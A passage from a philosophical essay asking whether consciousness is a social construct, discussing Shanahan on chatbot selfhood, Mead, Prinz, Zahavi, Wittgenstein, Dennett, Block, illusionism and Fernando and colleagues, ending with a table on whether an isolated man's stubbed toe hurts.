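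Shanahan expects society to settle how to talk about such machines through a long public conversation, informed by science. He thinks that if people come to agree, there is no further truth to find. This is hard to accept about pain. If the surgeons who once operated on babies without anaesthesia had persuaded everyone that babies feel nothing, the babies would have felt just as much pain. Shanahan could say that such an agreement would have been badly informed, because it ignored how babies behave and how their nerves work. But that reply seems to imply that the babies' pain was there to be discovered, whatever people agreed.

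*Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) also links consciousness to having a body, but it counts social interaction as a kind of embodiment relevant to machines, so chatbots might qualify as embodied. Its main question is what people owe AI systems, whether or not those systems are conscious. A relationship could create duties without creating feelings, so such duties don't support the constitutive claim.

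In *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025), Shanahan asks what "I" could mean when a chatbot uses it. He considers systems like those of early 2024, which had no memory between conversations. If a chatbot says "I am still learning", "I" must refer to something beyond the conversation, because any learning would come from later training. But if it denies saying something it said in another conversation, "I" must refer only to the current one. A user can copy a conversation, edit it or continue it with a different model. The computer can also pause between two words for any length of time without affecting the next one, whereas a person's brain has to keep up with events around it.

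Shanahan concludes that there are no ultimately right answers about the selfhood of such systems, only ways of speaking that people may come to accept. He thinks this also undermines the idea that there must be a right answer about whether the systems are conscious, since nobody can say who or what the conscious subject would be. Many later chatbots remember earlier conversations, which makes them a little less strange, but users can still copy and edit their replies.

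The inference from selfhood to consciousness is doubtful, though. Philosophers disagree about whether a split-brain patient has one stream of experience or two, but that is no reason to doubt that the patient feels pain.

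## Is consciousness a social construct?

Shanahan expects people to settle whether a machine is conscious by coming to agree on how to talk about it. Some thinkers similarly suggest that a person may have a self, or even feel anything, only because of how people treat one another, just as a banknote is worth something only because people accept it. Studies of infants, animals and people without language can help to show when consciousness appears, but they can't settle what it consists in, so much of this debate depends on argument.

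### A self made by other people

George Herbert Mead, who taught in Chicago in the early twentieth century, started from gestures. When one dog snarls, another may back off or snarl in return, and the first dog reacts to that. Neither needs any idea of what its own snarl means. Speech is different because speakers hear their own words much as their listeners do. In Mead's example, asking somebody to fetch a chair for a visitor prompts the listener to get it, but it also prompts the speaker, who will fetch it himself if the listener is slow.

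In Mead's terms, the speaker has taken the other person's attitude towards his own gesture. Children practise this when they play at being both the shopkeeper and the customer. Later they learn games such as baseball, in which each player must keep in mind what all the others expect. Once a child can respond to her own behaviour as other people would, she has become an object to herself, and Mead thought this is what having a self means.

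Esmaeilzadeh and Vaezi present this as a theory that consciousness is a social phenomenon rather than an individual one. Mead's own claim was narrower and concerned how self-consciousness develops. He distinguished self-consciousness from bodily sensation. A child, for example, could have a toothache long before she could think about how she looked to others. Mead thought that a self could not arise in complete solitude but could continue there once formed.

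The psychologist Wolfgang Prinz goes much further. Adults talk to a baby as if he already had wishes and made decisions, and they copy his smiles and frowns back to him. Prinz thinks the child gradually applies to himself what others attribute to him, and so imports his subjectivity from outside. His argument is roughly this:

1. An experience is conscious only if it is present to a self.
2. Nobody has a self until other people treat him as having one.
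3. So someone whom nobody ever treated in this way would have no conscious experiences.

Zahavi (2015), in *Self and other*, quotes Prinz's conclusion that people like Kaspar Hauser would be "unconscious zombies", which behave but feel nothing. Hauser was a teenager who appeared in Nuremberg in 1828 and said he had grown up alone in a dark cell, where he played with wooden horses. He is an awkward example because many historians think he made this up, and if his story was true, he apparently had experiences in the cell to remember.

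### Zahavi's minimal self

Dan Zahavi is a phenomenologist, a philosopher who studies experience from the point of view of the person having it. He agrees with Prinz that every experience belongs to a self, but disagrees that the self comes from other people. When the cook burns her hand, the pain is hers, not her husband's, however much he sympathises. This is true even if she isn't thinking about herself. Zahavi thinks this first-person character of experience is itself a minimal self, and that we are born with it. He thinks other people then help it develop into a much richer self, with things like a reputation and a life story.

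Zahavi argues that anyone who thinks experience gets its first-person character from language or concepts must say either that babies and animals have no experiences, or that a baby's experiences are present to her only as a chair is, as something anybody could observe. He finds both options absurd. A pain that is no more the baby's than the nurse's is hard to imagine. But Prinz would choose the first option and say that a child without a self feels nothing. Zahavi's argument therefore works against Prinz only if we have independent reason to think that babies feel things.

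Zahavi also argues that a social self presupposes a minimal one, because nobody can make commitments or interpret her own life without already having experiences of her own. Mead's theory seems to require something similar, since a child must notice her mother's reactions to learn how her mother sees her. Prinz could reply that the child's brain only has to register these reactions, much as a blindsight patient's brain registers shapes. This reply is coherent, but it implies that a baby spends months learning from faces and voices without consciously seeing or hearing them.

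Some critics thought Zahavi had included too much in the minimal self. The philosopher Marie Guillot distinguishes being aware of an experience, being aware of oneself, and being aware of the experience as one's own. In *Consciousness, Self-consciousness, Selfhood* (Zahavi, 2018), he answers that the three rarely occur together except when people reflect. The cook's minimal self is only the fact that her pain is present to her from a first-person point of view, not a separate thing that has the pain or an extra ingredient in it.

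The self Zahavi describes is so thin that some critics see little difference between believing in it and believing in no self. Zahavi accepts that much of that dispute is about words. If we call what he describes "subjectivity" and what Mead describes "self", both can be right. Prinz still disagrees with Zahavi, because Prinz thinks subjectivity also comes from other people.

Other researchers accept that there is a minimal self but trace it to bodily contact. A newborn can't feed or warm herself, so a carer picks her up and does it for her. *Development of interoception* reviews work on how infants come to sense the state of their own bodies, such as hunger or a racing heart. It describes this kind of contact as laying the foundations of the minimal self, and gives the carer "a constitutive role" in the baby's sense of her body. Bower, in *Sociality and the minimal self*, makes the related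 criticism that Zahavi has too narrow an idea of what it would mean for the self to be social.

The claim that every human self has a social origin is much easier to believe if being held counts as social, because almost every baby is held from birth. Being held may well teach a baby to tell hunger from cold, or to know where her body ends. But it seems being held can comfort her only if she already feels something.

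It is also unclear why contact with a carer should be part of the sense of being someone and not just a cause of it. *Minimal self-consciousness and the flying man argument* discusses a thought experiment by the medieval philosopher Avicenna, who imagined a man who comes into existence floating in the air, unable to see, hear or feel even his own limbs. Avicenna argued that this man would still be aware that he existed. Real people in sensory deprivation still feel their heartbeat and breathing. These feelings might help to cause their sense of being someone, or might even be part of it. Critics of the minimal self ask whether social contact could play a similar role. But an adult's heart is still beating while she has the experience, and her mother may have last held her thirty years ago. Contact that ended so long ago may have helped to cause her present experience, but it is hard to see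 how it could be part of it.

### The diary and the beetle

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein asked how words for sensations get their meaning. He imagined a man who writes "S" in a diary each time he has a certain sensation. The man can't define "S" in words that other people know, and the sensation doesn't show in his behaviour. He can only concentrate on the sensation and resolve to use "S" for it.

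A week later he feels something and writes "S" again. He thinks it is the same sensation, but he can check this only against his memory, which is what he needs to check. Wittgenstein compared this to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure its reports were true. Whatever seems right to the man will be right, so Wittgenstein concluded that it makes no sense to speak of "right" here and that the sign "S" has no meaning.

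He also imagined that everyone has a box containing something they call a "beetle", and that nobody can look into anyone else's box. People might have different things in their boxes, and some boxes might be empty. If people can still use the word "beetle" with one another, the word can't be the name of the thing in the box. If "pain" got its meaning by naming a private object, it would have the same problem. But people do teach one another the word. When a child falls over and cries, adults teach him exclamations, and later sentences, to use instead of crying.

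The philosopher A. J. Ayer objected in 1954 that every check eventually relies on something unchecked. A traveller who checks her memory of a train time against a timetable must still trust her eyes, so perhaps the man with the diary can trust his memory. Wittgenstein's defenders reply that the timetable at least exists independently of what she remembers.

The argument may not apply to every solitary speaker either. Wittgenstein allowed that "S" could become useful if the man found that his blood pressure rose whenever he wrote it. A castaway could invent a word for the pain in his foot and connect it with swelling and limping. Other people could learn the word if they met him. Saul Kripke argued in 1982 that, on Wittgenstein's view, following a rule makes sense only in relation to a community, but many other readers think a lone person can follow rules.

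Even if Wittgenstein was right, his conclusion is about meaning. To get from there to the claim that experience is social, we would need two further premises:

- nobody can have the concept of a sensation without a public word for it;
- nobody can have a sensation without having the concept of it.

Some philosophers accept something like the first premise. Wilfrid Sellars, for example, argued in 1956 that being aware of facts depends on language, but he didn't think that having sensations did. The second premise implies that a dog with a scalded paw feels nothing unless it has the concept of pain. Wittgenstein didn't draw this conclusion, and he insisted that he was not denying that people have sensations. His argument therefore supports the concept claim better than it supports the constitutive one.

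Dennett (2015), in *Why and How Does Consciousness Seem the Way it Seems?*, thinks the argument has not stood up especially well to its critics, and suggests an empirical claim in its place. His example is Yélî Dnye, which about three thousand people speak on Rossel Island, near New Guinea. It has ninety distinct sounds and thousands of verb forms, and adults who marry into the community hardly ever learn it. The linguist Stephen Levinson thinks it became so complicated because few outsiders ever needed to speak it. Dennett suggests that people's descriptions of their minds have instead become simple, because other people have always needed to understand them.

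This might help explain why a smell or a colour seems so hard to analyse. Wine lovers can learn to pick out several parts of a taste that once seemed simple. The idea is speculative, but if it is right, social life affects what people notice in their own experience as well as what they say about it.

### Software and feet

Dennett made the bolder claim that human consciousness is largely a product of culture. In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), he argued that it is too recent to be built into the brain, and that children acquire it like software, partly by learning to talk.

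He illustrated this with a story about early humans who were used to asking one another for help. One day, one of them asks a question aloud when nobody else is there. Hearing it prompts him to answer, and he finds that he already knew the answer. One part of his brain had the information, but the part that needed it could get it only through his mouth and ears. If people made a habit of talking to themselves, first aloud and later silently, they would have linked parts of the brain that their genes had left poorly connected.

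In *Get Real*, Dennett (1994) uses snakes to show what a poorly connected mind might be like. A snake uses sight or heat to strike a mouse, smell to track it after it runs off, and touch to find its head. If the mouse drops dead in front of it, the snake still follows the scent trail. A boa holding a mouse in its coils will search for it by smell. Parts of the snake have information about where the mouse is, but Dennett doubts that we can say the same of the snake as a whole. He proposes that people gradually acquire the connections snakes lack, largely from culture, and that these connections are crucial to consciousness.

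However, babies make some of these connections before they can talk. By five months, a speaker's lip movements affect which syllable babies hear. Culture may add more connections, but it doesn't seem to supply the first ones.

In *What Is Dennett's Theory a Theory of?*, Block accepts that culture influences experience but denies that culture creates it. People who go barefoot in the Himalayas have different feet from people who wear narrow high heels all day, but nobody thinks culture created feet. Block also borrows an example from Dennett. Suppose someone discovered a lost Bach cantata that began with the same seven notes as "Rudolph the Red-Nosed Reindeer". We could not hear it as people in Bach's Leipzig would have. Culture would have changed what the music was like for us, but it would not have given us the experience of hearing. Block adds that children take in their culture by seeing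 and hearing, rather than gaining those abilities from culture.

He supports this with Eleanor Rosch's research on the Dani people of New Guinea. Their language has only two colour words, but Rosch found that they remembered colours in many of the same ways as English speakers. In 2000, Debi Roberson and her colleagues reported that the Berinmo, another people of New Guinea, remembered colours more in line with their own colour words. If so, language affects memory for colours more than Block allowed, but it would still be affecting people who could already see them.

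Block's argument also applies to the suggestion by Kurthen, Grunwald and Elger (1999), in *Consciousness as a social construction*, that the notion of consciousness as a social construction could help to dissolve the puzzle of how experience is related to the brain. The notion helps only if consciousness is like money, whose value nobody expects to find in the paper of a banknote. Block (1999), in *Ridiculing social constructivism about phenomenal consciousness*, contrasts money, which is a cultural construction, with leukaemia, which is not. He argues that culture affects experience but is no part of what experience is.

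Dennett answers that Block gets this result by splitting consciousness into experience and access. Block asks whether culture could create each one, and says no both times. Dennett denies that the two are separate. He argues that a pain to which nobody had any kind of access would not be anybody's pain, so an explanation of experience must also explain how its owner has access to it.

Dennett also corrects his earlier claim, made in defence of Jaynes, that people can't be conscious without the concept of consciousness. He now thinks they need a certain family of concepts, which may not include that one. Learning a concept gives someone new abilities, and he thinks people may gain consciousness in this way. Block had granted that it takes culture to think of oneself in sophisticated ways, but called this banal. Dennett replies that the interesting claim is that it takes culture to *become*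 the kind of self that people are.

Dennett has a point about Block's method, but he still has to show that access comes from culture. He compares consciousness to fame. In his view, a content is conscious if it lasts long enough, and has enough influence in the brain, to affect things like memory and behaviour. A dog with a scalded paw stops playing, limps for the rest of the day and keeps away from the stove the next time. Its pain seems famous by this standard, though the dog didn't learn to respond this way from anyone. Dennett could reply that pain affects people in many more ways, because they can compare a burn with last year's, worry about scars and tell a doctor. That is true, but it shows only that culture adds to what people do with pain, which Block can accept.

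### Which came first?

Anyone who thinks that consciousness exists in the way money does also faces a problem of circularity:

1. A social construct exists only because people treat it as existing.
2. Treating something as existing is a mental act, such as believing in it or accepting it.
3. This mental act must be conscious.
4. So people must have been conscious before they could construct consciousness.
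5. Therefore, consciousness as a whole can't be a social construct.

The idea that children become conscious because their parents treat them as conscious doesn't explain how the first conscious people became conscious. The parents would have become conscious because their own parents treated them the same way, and so on back to people who had no conscious parents.

The argument is valid, but it is not obvious that the mental act must be conscious. People often accept banknotes without thinking about it. Dennett calls it a "Big Mistake" to suppose that people must be conscious before they can have concepts, and credits Jaynes with helping to overthrow the idea. But people who accept banknotes absent-mindedly are still conscious in other ways, so their habits don't show that creatures with no experience at all could set up a practice like money.

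Illusionists give a more thorough reply, which is that phenomenal consciousness only seems to exist, because the brain represents itself as having experiences with special felt qualities that nothing really has. If they are right, no mental act has ever been conscious in this sense, including the acts people used to set up money, marriage and law. The argument then fails, because treating something as existing can't require a property that nobody has.

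Dennett explains how a system can make judgements without such qualities by describing a military drone that must not fire on ambulances. The drone checks each frame of its video for a red cross. It can work directly on the digital signal, so it doesn't have to show the frames on an internal screen and look at them. Dennett thinks the brain does something similar. People who stare at a flag printed in the wrong colours and then look away seem to see a red stripe, although nothing in front of them or in their brains is red. Their brains have judged that there is a red stripe, and he thinks the seeming is just this judgement.

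Illusionism is hard to accept, however. Most illusions are experiences, as when a straight stick looks bent in water. If someone seems to herself to be in agony, it is natural to say that she really is, because seeming agony is already terrible. Illusionists reply that she really is in a bad state, but that "seeming" means only that her brain represents the state as having a special felt quality. This reply is consistent, but it requires her to deny that her pain really has that quality, which most people feel surer of than any theory.

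Illusionism also leaves very little for society to construct. Money is socially constructed, but a banknote really does buy bread. If phenomenal consciousness doesn't exist, society can at most have produced people's belief in it. An illusionist can escape the circle, but only by replacing the constitutive claim with something like the concept claim.

A constructivist who is not an illusionist could say that experience is real and that unconscious creatures created it by treating one another as conscious. Engineers could then presumably make a group of drones conscious by programming each one to classify the others as conscious. Also, nobody has explained how acceptance could make an injury hurt, whereas we understand how acceptance turns paper into money, because being money is largely a matter of what people will give for it.

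### Why experience seems inexplicable

Society might still help to explain why people find experience so puzzling. The philosopher David Chalmers calls this the meta-problem, the problem of explaining why people think there is a hard problem of consciousness. A solution only has to explain what people think and say.

Andy Clark and his colleagues proposed in 2019 that the brain is unusually certain about things like redness and pain. People can doubt almost everything else about a situation, such as whether they are dreaming, and still be certain of these. They then wonder what they are so certain of. Fernando and colleagues think this account leaves out other people, because a person could be certain of seeing red without ever trying to tell anyone what red is like.

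Their own explanation starts from people's wish for others to grasp exactly what their experiences are like. But people have to use words, gestures or pictures, which carry much less information than the senses do. Even Fernando and colleagues' figure of 190 bits a second for reading is too high, because it allows eight bits for each character. English is so predictable that a letter carries only about one bit of new information, so the true figure may be nearer 25.

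Fernando and colleagues argue that this loss affects explanation too. People have to agree on what they are explaining before they can explain it. Two astronomers can both point at an eclipse, but not at one astronomer's experience of red, and no description of that experience is complete, so any explanation seems to leave something out. Fernando and colleagues think people find experience mysterious because they expect words to convey more than they can.

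In this account, an animal could have rich experiences without finding them puzzling. Fernando and colleagues point out that apes trained to use symbols don't invent new ones for their feelings. They also suggest that people find it easy to imagine a zombie, which behaves like a person but feels nothing, because the idea draws on an early fear of someone who is present but doesn't respond. They see this fear in the "still face" experiment, in which a parent plays with a baby and then suddenly stops responding. The baby soon becomes distressed and tries to win the parent back. This explanation is hard to test, and philosophers' zombies differ from the unresponsive parent in an important way, because they respond as an ordinary person would.

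The main idea has difficulties too. No description captures every detail of a waterfall, but people don't conclude that waterfalls are beyond physics. Fernando and colleagues could answer that people don't long for others to understand a waterfall the way they long for others to understand their experiences. Simple experiences are a harder case. A clear blue sky contains far less detail than a busy street, yet its blueness seems at least as hard to explain. If lost information were the whole source of the puzzle, the street should be more mysterious. Fernando and colleagues might reply that even plain blue is tied to a great many possible eye movements and reactions that words leave out.

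Their theory does suggest a test. People who care most about being understood should find consciousness most puzzling, even when compared with people who have read as much philosophy. If they don't, the wish to be understood is probably not why people find it puzzling.

Although Fernando and colleagues explain the puzzle by its social causes, they are not illusionists. They say there is more to experiencing pink than judging something to be pink, since the judgement leaves out things like its warmth or the way it stands out against green. They also accept that their explanation "does not touch the logic of the hard problem itself". People might ask why there is experience because they want others to understand them, and the question could still be a good one, just as there could be life on Mars even if a lonely astronomer believes in it because he longs for company.

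### A stubbed toe

Suppose a man has never met another person or learned a word, because machines fed him and kept him warm when he was a baby. He stubs his toe, howls and clutches his foot. The table shows what each view implies about whether it hurts.

| View | Does it hurt? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Mead | Yes | Bodily sensation doesn't require a self |
| Prinz | No | Nobody has treated him as a self, so he has no self to feel it |
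| Zahavi | Yes | Experience has its first-person character without other people's help |
| The minimal self comes from touch | Unclear | Nobody has ever held him, but he may have feelings without a normal sense of his body |
| Wittgenstein | Yes | He behaves as people in pain do, though he has no word for it |
| Block | Yes | Pain is part of human biology |
| Dennett | Not obviously | His brain may lack connections that people get from culture |
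| Illusionism | Yes, in the everyday sense | He is in the same kind of bad state as anyone else, but nobody's pain has the special felt quality that it seems to have |
| Fernando and colleagues | Probably | Raw experience doesn't depend on public words |

Dennett came closest to discussing this man directly. In 1994 he imagined "Robinson Crusoe" humans who had each grown up in total isolation, with nobody to cuddle or talk to them. He denied it was obvious that there would be anything it was like for them to see or smell. He thought that the less a creature's mind works like a normal adult's, the less sure we can be that the question even makes sense, and gave a python and an eight-month fetus as examples. In 2015 he was more cautious, writing that he was not saying everyday consciousness would be absent without human company, only that such a person's inner life would be harder for us to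 understand than the speech of the Rossel Islanders.

His earlier doubt is more reasonable about some experiences than others. We may have little idea what a sunset would be like for this man, or whether he could be bored. The pain of a stubbed toe needs much less interpretation. The man can protect his foot and avoid the rock tomorrow without any concepts from culture.

Fernando and colleagues' answer is less certain than it looks. They say that to experience something as pink, a person must be able to judge that it is pink. If the same is true of pain, and the judgement needs words, the man feels no pain. But they also say that people without language still interpret what they sense, which suggests that he can make the judgement without words.

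Only Prinz's view implies a definite no, and octopuses are a good reason to doubt it. A mother octopus usually dies at about the time her eggs hatch, so young octopuses grow up with no parent to treat them as someone. Yet the octopuses in Crook's experiment behaved as if the acid hurt them. If that is good evidence of pain in an octopus, similar behaviour would be at least as good evidence in a man, whose nerves and brain are much more like ours. Prinz could say that both react without feeling anything, but he would need some reason besides his theory. If Mead is right, the man couldn't feel embarrassed about hopping.
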